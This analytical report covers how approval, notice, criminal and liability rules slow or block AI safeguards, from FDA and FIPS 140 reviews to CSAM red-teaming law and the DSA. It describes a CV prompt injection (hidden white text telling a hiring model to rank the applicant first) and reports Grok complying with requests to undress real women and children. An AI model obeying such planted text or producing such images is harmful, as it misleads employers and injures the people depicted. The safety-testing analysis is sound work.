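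A company might make software that looks for bleeding on brain scans. Its plan lets it retrain the software on images from new scanners, provided that the new version finds at least 92 percent of bleeds and raises false alarms on no more than 10 percent of healthy scans. The company could immediately release a version that finds 95 percent of bleeds with an 8 percent false alarm rate, but not one that finds 96 percent with a 13 percent false alarm rate, even if some doctors would prefer it. It also couldn't immediately release a version that looks for tumours as well, because the FDA never assessed that use.

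The plan lets the FDA review changes before a repair is needed. But a maker can only plan for changes it can foresee, and attackers look for flaws that nobody foresaw. The maker could instead describe a type of response, such as new checks on incoming images, and include a test that every version must pass. A general permission to "improve security" would be too vague for the FDA to assess.

### Encryption and the validation queue

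US federal agencies must encrypt sensitive data with hardware or software validated under FIPS 140, a standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The vendor of this hardware or software, called a cryptographic module, hires an accredited laboratory to test it. The laboratory's report then waits in a queue for government reviewers, who examine it, question the laboratory and issue a certificate that is generally valid for five years.

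The certificate covers only the version that the laboratory tested. An agency that installs a patch may no longer be using a validated module, even if the patch fixes a flaw that criminals are exploiting. Lawlor (2025), who works for a testing laboratory, notes that the programme has ways to update a certificate for security flaws without repeating the whole process. But the laboratory and the reviewers still have to process the update, and until they finish, the agency must choose between the certified version and the patched one.

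Estimates of the waiting time differ widely. Lawlor said in October 2025 that a typical validation at the lowest of the four security levels took about a year, including only two to four months of testing. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* gives 18 to 30 months and says reports wait nearly two years before review begins. ABI's analysis concerns specialised encryption hardware, which may explain part of the gap. Archer (2026), writing for a software vendor in *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*, reports progress in reducing the backlog, but the vendor has its own module in the queue and therefore a reason to reassure customers. A copy of NIST's list in sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026) shows 244 modules in process in late July. Reviewers are not responsible for all of the delay, since the laboratory or the vendor may have to take the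 next step, according to NIST's *Modules In Process List*.

Whether a patch should wait for review depends on which harm is greater. Let *h* be the weekly harm from the known flaw and *T* the length of the review in weeks. Let *p* be the chance that the patch has a serious fault that the review would catch, and *H* the harm that fault would do. Waiting is worthwhile only if

*p* × *H* > *h* × *T*.

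Suppose, with invented numbers, that the flaw costs users $10,000 a week and that 2 percent of patches have a fault that would cost $5 million. The review then saves users an expected $100,000 (0.02 × $5 million), which equals ten weeks of harm from the flaw. An eight-week review would be sensible, but a year-long one would cost users $520,000 to save them $100,000.

NIST has tried to shorten the wait for validation. In 2024 it introduced interim validation, a lighter review for reports submitted before that year. Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue* reproduces NIST's plan to process interim validation requests from June and the remaining reports afterwards. NIST is also working on automating the tests, but testing is a small part of the wait. One missing document can still hold up a finished module. Geomys, which maintains the encryption module for the programming language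 Go, completed its testing but could not submit its report until it received a separate certificate for the module's source of randomness.

An AI provider with federal customers may need encryption validated under FIPS 140 to protect those customers' prompts, but the standard does not cover the provider's misuse filters. A similar validation requirement would suit the filters poorly, because a provider that improved a classifier every week would need 52 validations a year, and attackers could study the certified version while newer ones awaited validation.

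### What the EU counts as a substantial modification

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to undergo a conformity assessment before they go on sale. The assessment checks that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, risk management and human oversight. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Under the Act's current text, as marked up in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it. The 2026 amendments kept this definition but postponed the duties for hiring tools and other listed uses to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

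The word "affects" is difficult because, read literally, it includes changes that improve compliance. For example, some applicants hide white text in their CVs that tells the model to rank them first. A provider that adds a filter against this trick makes the rankings more accurate. Accuracy is one of the Act's requirements, so the filter affects compliance.

EU product law generally supports a narrower reading of "substantial modification". *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) traces the term to older product rules, under which a change is substantial if it creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk. The Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of digital products, is even clearer. Under its recitals (EUR-Lex), a security update that aims to reduce risk and doesn't change the product's purpose is not a substantial modification, even if it changes how the product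 performs. The AI Act contains no such statement, and Schnurr lists reconfigured filters, replaced guardrails and changed safety thresholds among the changes that may affect compliance.

A new filter could therefore trigger a new assessment, but probably not if it only removed hidden text and left other applicants' rankings unchanged. A new assessment would be sensible if the filter also rejected genuine CVs with unusual formatting, including some from blind applicants who use special software, because that would create a new risk.

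Training a model to refuse is more likely to trigger these procedures. Suppose the provider trains a hiring model to refuse to guess an applicant's health from gaps in employment. The training changes weights that the model also uses for other tasks, so every applicant's ranking may shift a little. The provider would have to retest accuracy and bias to know whether the system still complied.

Providers can avoid much of this by planning changes in advance, as makers of medical devices do. Article 43(4) expressly exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented, but only for systems that continue to learn after sale. The general definition also excludes planned changes, whether or not the system continues to learn. The provider of the hiring tool could state in its first assessment that it will update the hidden-text filter as new tricks appear and release each update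 only if the rankings of 5,000 ordinary test CVs stay the same.

Even when a new assessment is necessary, it may not take long. For most of the listed uses, including hiring, the provider carries out the assessment itself and doesn't have to wait for an outside reviewer. Outside bodies are involved mainly in some biometric systems and in products such as medical devices. Under the EU's general guidance on product rules, the provider also need not repeat tests on aspects that the change did not affect. However, a provider that assesses itself can write a vague plan and later claim that it covered almost anything.

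The Act's emergency exception, Article 46, is less helpful. It lets a national authority approve a system before the assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as protecting life and health. But the authority must first conclude that the system meets the requirements, which is much of what the assessment is meant to establish.

Even improvements are worth reviewing. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's surgical risk and a second uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm after the operation. An update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients. This slightly changes what its scores mean, so the second system may raise alarms too late even though it hasn't changed. A provider that reviews only its own product would miss this problem.

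Article 111's treatment of older systems is harder to defend. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. A provider can therefore avoid the duties by leaving an old hiring tool unchanged, while a competitor that overhauls its tool's safeguards may have to comply in full. Systems for public authorities must eventually comply even if their design doesn't change.

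The European Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026. Schnurr asked for lists of changes that do and do not count as substantial, and warned that a broad reading would discourage providers from improving their systems. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the series in which his paper appeared, and such companies would benefit from a narrow reading. But he also suggested periodic checks on whether many small updates add up to a substantial modification, which would close a loophole.

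### Reasons and appeals

Other procedures apply when a company acts against a particular user. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services, which store information for their users, to give reasons when they remove a user's content or suspend an account because the content is illegal or breaks their terms. Article 17 requires this statement of reasons to include the facts behind the decision, the legal or contractual rule, any use of automated tools, and the ways to challenge the decision. Online platforms, which are hosting services that also spread content to the public, must accept complaints for at least six months and may not rely on software alone to decide them. Small firms are exempt from the rules on complaints.

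These duties rarely delay the safeguard. The service must send its reasons by the time the restriction takes effect, but it usually doesn't have to warn the user beforehand. However, platforms must warn users before suspending them for frequently posting clearly illegal content.

The greater danger is that the reasons teach an abuser what to avoid. Suppose a provider closes any account that shows one of three warning signs, such as payment with a particular kind of prepaid card, and that a fraudster can think of twenty signs it might be using. If each closure notice names the sign, he loses three accounts and gets through with the fourth. Without the notices, he has to guess which three signs to avoid, and there are

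(20 × 19 × 18) ÷ (3 × 2 × 1) = 1,140

possible combinations. He could also change all twenty features at once, but that would cost him more time and money.

The DSA partly addresses this problem by exempting deceptive high-volume commercial content, such as advertisements from thousands of fake accounts, from the duty to explain removals. A platform that deletes a million of these advertisements does not have to explain each deletion, and spammers do not receive explanations they could use to test its filter. But the exemption would not cover a stalker, who is not selling anything, or an extortionist who writes to ten victims individually.

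In those cases, the service can explain what the user did without revealing exactly how it found out. For example, it can say that the user threatened people from several accounts, which gives an innocent user enough information to respond. If it also says that the accounts shared a device number, a guilty user learns that switching phones could help them avoid detection. Article 17 requires reasons to be as precise as reasonably possible in the circumstances, which probably allows the service to make this distinction. However, the statement must include the facts the service relied on, and sometimes the shared device is the main one.

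Wrongly suspended users need reasons because they cannot otherwise correct the mistake. A toxicologist who asks a chatbot about lethal doses may not know which of her 400 questions caused the suspension. If she learns it was one about poisoning a water supply, she can show that she was writing a safety plan for a waterworks. Users need appeals just as much. The New York Times reported in 2022 that Google had closed the account of a San Francisco father who had photographed his young son's swollen genitals for a doctor. Police found no crime, but Google did not restore the account, and he lost his email, his phone number and years of photographs.

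### Ninety days' notice

For open-ended contracts made since 28 April 2026, a British payment firm that wants to close a customer's account must give 90 days' notice, up from two months, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025). It must also give reasons specific enough for the customer to understand the decision. The government had promised such rules in 2023, after the bank Coutts closed the politician Nigel Farage's account and an internal document showed that his views had played a part.

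DLA Piper (2025) lists exceptions for money laundering, terrorist funding, immigration and public order, but none for a firm's credit risk or reputation. A payment firm that wanted to drop a lawful seller of phone-tracking apps, because jealous husbands use them to follow their wives, would normally have to keep handling the seller's payments for three months. However, corporate customers can agree to give up this protection. HM Treasury's *Payment service contract termination rule changes* also notes that either side may still treat a contract as ended after a serious, uncorrected breach, so a firm that had banned tracking apps in its terms could act sooner. The firm can also use its power to delay suspicious payments while the notice runs.

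Giving a customer reasons can be illegal as well as unwise. In Britain, a bank commits an offence if it reveals that it has reported suspected money laundering to the authorities and this is likely to harm an investigation. The Treasury therefore promised firms limited flexibility to withhold notice or reasons where giving them would conflict with other legal duties. As a result, an innocent customer whom the bank suspects may be told nothing, even though such customers most need an explanation.

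### Which procedures apply to chatbots

Few of these procedures clearly apply to a general AI chat service.

| Procedure | Application to a general chat service |
|---|---|
| FDA review of changes | Only if the provider offers it for diagnosis or treatment |
| FIPS 140 validation | Only the encryption, when federal agencies are customers |
| New assessment under the AI Act | Only if someone adapts the service to a high-risk use |
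| Reassessment under the Cyber Resilience Act | Possibly for an installed app from December 2027; generally not for a website |
| Reasons under the DSA | Arguably, if the provider counts as a hosting service |
| Appeals under the DSA | Probably only for features that publish users' content |
| 90 days' notice in UK payment law | No |

The high-risk duties in the European Commission's *AI Act* apply to particular uses, such as exam scoring, recruitment and credit decisions, so a provider can add a filter to a general chatbot without a conformity assessment. If a recruitment company builds a CV-ranking tool on the chatbot, the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system and has to consider whether each update from its supplier is a substantial modification. It might ask the supplier to freeze the model, which would also delay improvements to the safeguards trained into it. Agents complicate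 this further, because an agent that works across a company's systems may start ranking staff even though nobody assigned it the task.

The Cyber Resilience Act mostly excludes software that people use remotely, as Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains. It does cover apps that users install, along with any remote processing those apps cannot function without, which may well include the model. This should not slow security fixes much, since the Act treats updates that reduce cybersecurity risk favourably.

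The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the least settled of these laws. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. Services qualify at 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had declared 159.1 million, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). EMARKETER's *ChatGPT earns search engine designation in the EU* says the Commission based the designation on ChatGPT's ability to respond to users' questions, including by searching the web. OpenAI has until about the end of 2026 to meet the extra duties, which include assessing and reducing the risks its service creates.

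The designation does not by itself entitle a suspended user to reasons or an appeal, because the DSA gives those rights to users of hosting services and online platforms, not of search engines as such. ChatGPT stores users' conversations for them, which is a good argument that it is also a hosting service. The argument that it is an online platform is weaker, except where users publish something through it, such as a custom assistant. Even if ChatGPT falls into one or both categories, refusing to answer one question probably does not require a statement of reasons, since the user keeps both the content and the account. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many of the open questions to be resolved only as the Commission begins to supervise the service.

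EU data protection law may fill part of the gap. If software alone closes an account and the loss seriously affects the user, as it might for someone who runs a business through the service, the user can generally demand that a person review the decision. This rule may not apply if a trained employee already checks each suspension, in which case users depend mainly on the appeal procedure the provider chooses to offer.

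## Criminal laws that bar safety testing

Approval and notice rules usually delay a safeguard, but criminal law can rule one out. For example, red teaming an image model for CSAM in the usual way is a crime in many countries. If the model's protections fail, the tester has produced and now possesses an illegal image, and even if they hold, the tester has asked for one. These offences depend on what a person knowingly does, so a good motive is not a defence.

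There are good reasons for the ban, since each new copy of an abuse image harms the child in it again, and offenders would claim to be researchers if that kept them out of prison. *Position*, the 2026 paper by researchers at Thorn and Carnegie Mellon University, calls the restrictions "ethical and necessary" but argues that they make standard AI safety methods unusable where strong guarantees matter most.

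### What US law forbids and excuses

Federal law makes it a crime to produce, distribute or knowingly possess child sexual abuse material, which the statutes still call "child pornography". The definition covers photographs of real abuse, pictures altered to show an identifiable child, and computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from images of a real minor.

The First Amendment protects some of the computer-generated images. The Supreme Court held in the early 2000s that it covers wholly virtual images unless they are obscene, but appeals courts have mostly found no such protection for images of identifiable children. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI, explained this distinction in Hendrix's interview *The Policy Implications of Grok's 'Mass Digital Undressing Spree'* (2026).

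Obscene images of children are punishable even if the child does not exist. Traverse Legal's *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?* describes the case of Anderegg, a man accused of making such images with Stable Diffusion, an image model that anyone can download. In 2025 a federal court in Wisconsin dismissed the charge of private possession, because of a constitutional rule protecting what people keep at home, but let the production and distribution charges proceed. That rule does little to protect a company. Virtual images are protected if they are not obscene and do not resemble a real child, but a tester cannot rely on this because nobody knows before running a prompt whether the result will meet both conditions.

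The statutory defences are narrow. A person accused of possession has a defence if they can show that they had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police, without letting anyone else see them. This defence helps someone who comes across an image by accident, but it does not cover production. A useful test might run thousands of prompts, keep the failures and pass them to the engineers who have to fix the model, and each of those steps would forfeit the defence.

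The other exceptions help companies detect CSAM rather than test models. According to *Position*, a provider may in certain cases turn CSAM found on its own service into embeddings (numerical summaries of the images) and train a detector on them. The provider can access the images directly only by partnering with the police or a reporting hotline.

A company that discovers CSAM must also report it to NCMEC, but the law does not require the company to look for it. Traverse Legal's *Does My AI Company Have to Report Illegal Content?* emphasises that the duty to report depends on what the platform knows, so inspecting prompts or outputs can create it. The Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026), a guide from an industry alliance, says that the duty covers illegal images that turn up during red teaming, even if nobody was trying to produce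 them. A company that tests more may therefore report more and look worse. The guide gives the example of 500 harmful outputs, which would be 50 percent of 1,000 attempts but 0.005 percent of 10 million.

The alliance has written a template for such reports to NCMEC, which states that the image came from a test and that there is no typical suspect or victim. This matters because Techdirt's *Another Look At The STOP CSAM Act* (2025) reports that not all platforms consistently tick the "Generative AI" box on NCMEC's form. If nobody ticks it, investigators may spend time looking for a child who does not exist.

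### The case for a federal safe harbour

Pfefferkorn wants Congress to let AI companies test their models for CSAM without fear of prosecution. Her case rests partly on a study she wrote with Stanford colleagues, based on interviews with 52 people, including teachers, police officers, legislators and platform staff. The study's main finding on testing is that legal risk hinders red teaming at mainstream AI companies, according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. Pfefferkorn told Hendrix that employees feared going to prison for doing their jobs and their employers feared prosecution and bad publicity.

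Few of the 52 interviewees could speak about this from experience. Eight worked at online platforms, a category that includes AI companies, and the team could not get interviews with firms that sell red teaming (Pfefferkorn, 2025, *Addressing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*). Companies also have an interest in blaming the law, but Thorn, a child protection organization, describes the same problem. In *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025), Thorn engineer David Rust-Smith says the organization would do more red teaming itself if it knew which parts were legally risky. When one of Thorn's own models performs badly, its engineers have to wait for partners who are legally allowed to store and review CSAM to tell them what went wrong.

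Arkansas has exempted adversarial testing from its law on possessing CSAM. Mithani points out that such exemptions give no protection against federal law. A company that follows Arkansas's rules could still face a federal charge.

The Justice Department could act without Congress. In 2022 it announced that it would not charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal law against computer hacking, and it could issue a similar letter for CSAM testing. A letter would be quick, but a later administration could withdraw it, as President Trump did with President Biden's executive orders on AI. Prosecutors might then charge a company for tests it had run while the letter was in force. The Department could instead make private agreements with individual companies, but Pfefferkorn doubts that this would work for more than a few. She prefers a short statute, and cites the REPORT Act of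 2024, which passed the Senate unanimously and made companies keep the material in their CSAM reports for a year.

A safe harbour is politically difficult because it looks like a favour to large technology companies. Pfefferkorn told Mithani that some people in Congress think "Big Tech ought to be punished, not helped". The objection would be stronger if she were asking for immunity when users make illegal images, but a safe harbour for testing can leave that liability in place.

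Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, made the demand more urgent. *There's One Easy Solution to the A.I. Porn Problem* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) recounts that Musk announced a feature for editing images and video on Christmas Eve 2025, and that users then asked Grok to edit photographs of real women and children to show them in bikinis or worse. Over ten minutes, Reuters counted 102 attempts to put people in bikinis, and Grok complied with about one in five. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, while the EU and Britain opened investigations, according to Tech Policy Press' *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Newser's *Child Pornography Laws Have a Major Flaw* (2026) reports that Pfefferkorn called for immediate hearings and a safe harbour to avoid repeating "years of government inaction".

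Grok is a poor example of the problem Pfefferkorn wants to solve. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* agrees that the law restricts testing too much but doubts that xAI is very interested in a safer model. That doubt is reasonable, because xAI could have tested whether Grok would undress people on a photograph of a consenting adult employee. Pfefferkorn also told Hendrix that, months earlier, about a dozen xAI workers had told a reporter how often users asked for CSAM. The company therefore had ways to find the weakness without breaking the law. A safe harbour would help developers who want to test but are afraid to, and developers who don't want to test could no longer use the law as an excuse.

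Several bills in Congress address related problems. The Senate has passed the Safe Cloud Storage Act, which went to the House on 21 May 2026, according to BillTrack50's *Safe Cloud Storage Act*. It would protect approved cloud companies that store CSAM for the police, but not companies that test models. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) shows that a House bill to prohibit child pornography made with AI had not advanced past introduction by June. A third bill, from Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim, concerns CSAM in training data, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse*. Bills that this Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce them.

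### Britain's testing defence

Britain has chosen a statutory defence, under which a tester commits no punishable offence if certain facts are shown. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 became law on 29 April 2026. While the bill was before Parliament, Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, explained the plan in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025). He wrote that the existing law blocked companies from testing what an AI model could produce, or exposed them to significant legal risk, so developers could not tell when their safeguards failed.

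The defence applies only if the Secretary of State has made regulations that say which offences it covers and has authorised the person who does the testing. An engineer without authorisation cannot use it, however careful the test. The Act does not limit authorisation to companies. When the government announced the plan in November 2025, it had in mind both AI developers and child-protection organisations such as the IWF.

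The bill originally covered only tests for CSAM. The government widened it to other material about child sexual abuse, such as advice on grooming, and to two kinds of content that mainly harm adults: extreme pornography and intimate images made or shared without consent. Tests can therefore cover chatbots that write text as well as image models. The defence can apply throughout the United Kingdom.

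Passing the Act did not by itself make any test lawful, and British developers face the same risk as before until regulations are in force and the Secretary of State has authorised a tester. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), dated 11 May, still described the defence as a power to permit "relevant organisations" to test, and it named neither an organisation nor a starting date.

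The Act also creates a new offence of adapting, possessing or supplying an AI model optimised to make CSAM, punishable by up to five years in prison. The government says this will not criminalise ordinary AI developers. But a safety researcher who downloads such a model to learn how offenders altered it would possess one, and would need the testing defence.

A power to permit testing helps only companies that want to test. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* calls for going further, with a regulatory requirement that AI products be safe by design. Gaps in public documentation give some support for that demand. *Position* reports that, of 14 widely used image and video generators, only OpenAI's two Sora models had published sections on child safety and CSAM. Five of the 14 had no public model card, the standard document describing a model and its risks. Some of these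 companies may have good safeguards they do not describe, but outsiders cannot tell whether they do.

The government would have to permit testing before requiring it, because otherwise companies would have to commit a crime to comply. It could then require the makers of powerful image models to have an authorised body test the models before release. This would probably be better than making every developer run the tests itself, which would put illegal images in hundreds of offices, many without trained staff. The body would need enough staff to avoid a queue like the one for encryption certificates.

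### German providers and the duty they may already have

In Germany, a developer may commit a crime by failing to prevent CSAM. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger et al., 2026) examines when this could happen. Two computer scientists wrote a basic scenario in which a user in Germany downloads a general image model and uses it to make realistic CSAM. They varied one feature at a time, such as the model's purpose, its content filters or whether it ran on the provider's servers. Two public prosecutors and two legal scholars analysed the scenarios separately, and the group discussed their differences until everyone agreed.

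They concluded that the user would be the main offender, but that the person legally responsible for the model could be guilty of aiding and abetting. Because German criminal law applies only to individuals, this person might be a company's chief executive or a lone researcher who published the model. The prosecution would have to prove intent, but showing that the provider recognised and accepted the risk would be enough.

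Content moderation is therefore important evidence. A provider that used state-of-the-art measures to cut the risk to a tolerable level is unlikely to have aided and abetted. Missing or outdated measures may suggest that the provider accepted the risk. The measures must be up to date when the user gets access, which is at download for a model that people run themselves and at each request for an online service. Forbidding CSAM in the terms of use does not protect the provider, and may even show that it foresaw the danger.

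Mojica-Hanke and colleagues recommend red teaming as one of the measures but do not discuss whether the testers could be prosecuted. German law exempts some handling of CSAM that serves only official tasks, tasks agreed with a public authority, or professional duties. A developer could argue that safety testing is a professional duty, and a written agreement from the authorities would strengthen that argument. Without one, the developer risks prosecution if it tests too directly, and also if it tests too little and its safeguards turn out to be weak.

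These conclusions are the reasoned opinion of four lawyers. The group knew of no criminal case against an AI provider, and says that other experts might disagree. It mentions a precedent that explains why companies worry. In 1998 a Munich court gave the head of the internet provider CompuServe's German branch a suspended two-year sentence because customers had accessed CSAM through the service. A higher court overturned the conviction the following year, but internet providers did not have legal certainty until 2007.

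### Impostors, trauma and indirect tests

An offender could pose as a tester to make abuse images legally. To prevent this, Pfefferkorn, in Mithani, would give immunity only to people whom a particular company employs or has under contract. That would exclude someone who claims after his arrest that he was doing research at home, but not an offender who gets a job on the testing team or registers his own company. The British system is safer because the government approves testers in advance, although it is slower and gives ministers a say in who may examine a company's product. Either system would need rules on where testing takes place, who sees the results and when the images are destroyed. Both would probably leave out independent researchers, whose need for a safe harbour extends beyond CSAM.

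Testing can also harm the people who do it. *Position* cites research on trauma among content moderators, police officers and people who label data. Software can reduce testers' exposure by writing the prompts, judging the results and blurring the images. But image models often fail on unusual prompts that automated tools do not try, so some human testers remain necessary. Researchers are also working on methods that examine a model before it finishes generating an image. These would protect staff and might also avoid the offence, though a cautious lawyer would want the law to state this explicitly.

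Indirect tests would avoid both dangers if they were good enough. For example, a company can check whether its prompt filter recognises dangerous requests while the image generator is disconnected, so that no image can result. This is a sensible test of the filter, but it doesn't show what the generator would draw if a request got through, or whether it would produce an illegal image that nobody had asked for.

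Researchers study the generator itself by using a harmless combination as a stand-in. In *Position*, they trained image models on 4,000 photographs of blond people without glasses and a varying number of photographs of other people with glasses. No training photograph showed a blond person with glasses, but the models still generated some. They did so in about 0.1 percent of pictures when trained with 750 photographs of people with glasses, and in 1.5 percent when trained with 1,000. In a second experiment with black hair, the researchers steered the models towards the combination and had a success rate of 27 percent with only 250 photographs. A model that seldom combines two things by itself may therefore do so readily when a user steers it.

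The same method suggests that cleaning the training data is not enough. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025), researchers removed about 94 percent of the pictures of children from a model's training data. The model could still draw a child wearing glasses, with the glasses standing in for nudity.

These experiments are better at exposing a weak protection than at proving a strong one. There is good reason to distrust a filter for CSAM if it fails on glasses, but one that works on glasses may still fail on CSAM, because the number of pictures a model needs could differ and offenders use words that testers may not know. Thorn suggests a stricter assumption, that any model able to draw both a child and a naked adult can also draw CSAM. That is a good reason to keep adult material out of the training data, but a developer who wants to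 allow adult content will fail this test however good its other safeguards are, and the result won't show which safeguard to improve. Developers can therefore use indirect tests for much of the early work and have authorised people run a small number of direct tests at the end.

Even direct tests would leave much of the problem unsolved. According to *Position*, most AI-generated abuse material comes from open-source models, which offenders retrain on their own computers. A developer with permission to test could find out before releasing a model how easily others could undo its protections, but could do little about models already released.

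### The nuclear classifier

AI developers face a similar problem with nuclear weapons, because their staff may not have the knowledge they need to test the model. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it is created, unless the government declassifies it. Only people with a security clearance and a need to know may see it. An engineer at an AI company who lacks that access cannot look up whether a model's answer about a bomb is correct, or easily judge whether a question comes from a physics student or from someone trying to build a weapon.

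In this case, the government had people who could lawfully do the testing. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the American nuclear stockpile, began examining Anthropic's Claude models in a classified setting in 2024. The NNSA then drew up a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations from harmless ones, in a form it could share with engineers who had no clearance. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, which it announced in August 2025. It tested the classifier on artificial conversations, so the company needed neither nuclear secrets nor its users' chats. In preliminary tests the classifier sorted 96 percent of conversations correctly, and Anthropic began using it on real traffic.

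That figure does not show how well the classifier works against a skilled opponent, who may ask about one small component at a time. The partnership also depended on good relations between a company and the government, and in a separate case in 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out. But the division of labour was sensible, since the agency contributed its knowledge without giving up the secrets, and the company contributed the software.

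NCMEC and the IWF already share hashes of known CSAM images, much as the NNSA shared its list of signs, but there is no equivalent of the NNSA's own tests. The police could lawfully run them, but *Position* points out that they may lack the money or technical skill. The government also uses security clearances to decide whom to trust with nuclear secrets, and no clearance exists for CSAM. Congress could fund a small police or government laboratory to run the direct tests and tell developers only which safeguards failed. Companies would then need no immunity, because their staff would never make or hold an illegal image, but they would have to wait for the laboratory's results each time they changed a model.

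## Liability for screening, reporting and sharing warnings

Liability can discourage screening even where screening is legal. American online services learned this in the 1990s, after two courts in New York decided similar defamation cases in opposite ways.

In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), the online service CompuServe was sued over a daily newsletter it carried, which had allegedly defamed a competing publication. Outside firms wrote the newsletter and ran the forum where it appeared, and CompuServe did not see the newsletter before its subscribers did. A federal court compared CompuServe to a bookshop, which is liable for a defamatory book only if it knows or has reason to know of the defamation. The court ruled for CompuServe because it neither knew nor had reason to know.

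In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), an anonymous user of Prodigy's financial message board accused a brokerage and its president of fraud. Prodigy advertised itself as a service for families and had content guidelines, software that screened for offensive words, and volunteers who could delete messages. Users posted about 60,000 messages a day, far more than the staff could read. A state court ruled that Prodigy's control over content made it a publisher, like a newspaper, and therefore responsible for the post even if nobody at the company had noticed it.

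After these rulings, a service that removed some bad posts was in a worse legal position than one that removed none. Prodigy could have protected itself by giving up moderation, or by deleting anything that might lead to a lawsuit. But deleting that much might have removed a useful warning about the brokerage, whose president pleaded guilty to securities fraud in 1999.

### Section 230 and the rival's software

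Congress overturned the Prodigy decision in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Subsection (c)(1) stops courts from treating a service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, which protects a service whose moderators miss a defamatory post. Subsection (c)(2) protects a service from liability for restricting, voluntarily and in good faith, material it considers violent, harassing "or otherwise objectionable". It also protects companies that supply others with the technical means to restrict such material, including the makers of spam filters.

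The protection for filters is limited. Malwarebytes sells software that finds and blocks unwanted programs. In 2016 it changed its criteria and began flagging two products from Enigma Software, a direct competitor, as potentially unwanted. Enigma sued, alleging that Malwarebytes did this to take its customers. Malwarebytes replied that Enigma used deceptive tactics to scare people into downloading its programs.

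In *Enigma v. Malwarebytes* (2019), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled two to one for Enigma, holding that "otherwise objectionable" does not include software that a company blocks to harm a competitor. The court allowed Enigma to try to prove that Malwarebytes had this motive, but did not find that it had. Judge Johnnie Rawlinson dissented because she thought the statute was as broad as its words and only Congress could narrow it.

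The majority's reading is sensible, because otherwise a dominant security company could disable its rivals' products and claim to be protecting users. But it also helps some of the firms that filters are meant to stop, because the seller of a fake virus scanner can also claim to be a competitor. A security company that blocks the scanner may then have to pay for years of litigation before a court looks at the evidence.

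Section 230 helps AI companies less than it helped message boards. Subsection (c)(1) covers only information from someone else, and a chatbot's provider arguably creates the chatbot's answers, at least in part. The legislators who wrote the section, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have said that it does not protect generative AI. Subsection (c)(2) is not limited to information from someone else, so a provider could still rely on it when a user complains about a blocked request. An AI provider may therefore be much better protected when it blocks too much than when it blocks too little, which is a reason to set filters strictly. In the western states, subsection (c)(2) probably would not cover a measure aimed at competitors, such as Anthropic's plan to degrade answers for people building rival models.

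### What a European host knows

Under Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a hosting service is not liable for a user's illegal content if it does not know about the content, or if it removes the content promptly after finding out. A person claiming damages need only show that the host was aware of facts that made the illegality apparent. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice held that a company's own investigations can give it this awareness. A host whose moderator opens a file can therefore lose its protection for that file, which it would otherwise have kept until someone complained.

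Article 7 is meant to reassure hosts that want to search for illegal content. A service does not lose its protection from liability "solely because" it does so voluntarily, in good faith and diligently. For example, a host that checks 10,000 listings for counterfeit medicines and misses 50 is no more liable for those 50 than a host that checked nothing.

Article 7 protects a host less when a moderator sees illegal content but misjudges it. Suppose a reviewer reads a listing for "research chemicals", thinks it is legal and leaves it online, and a buyer dies. A court might find that the illegality was apparent from the listing. The host would then be liable because of what its reviewer knew, not solely because it had searched. Article 7 does not specify how much a reviewer must understand before the company counts as knowing, or whether a software alert that nobody has read is enough.

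The article also mentions only illegal content and measures needed to comply with the law. Much moderation enforces a company's own rules against legal material, such as praise for starvation diets, and the article does not clearly protect it. The conditions of good faith and diligence are also open to dispute. According to the DSA's recitals, a diligent service acts objectively and proportionately, and any automated tools it uses are reliable enough to keep errors as low as possible. A claimant could cite a high error rate as evidence that the host was not diligent.

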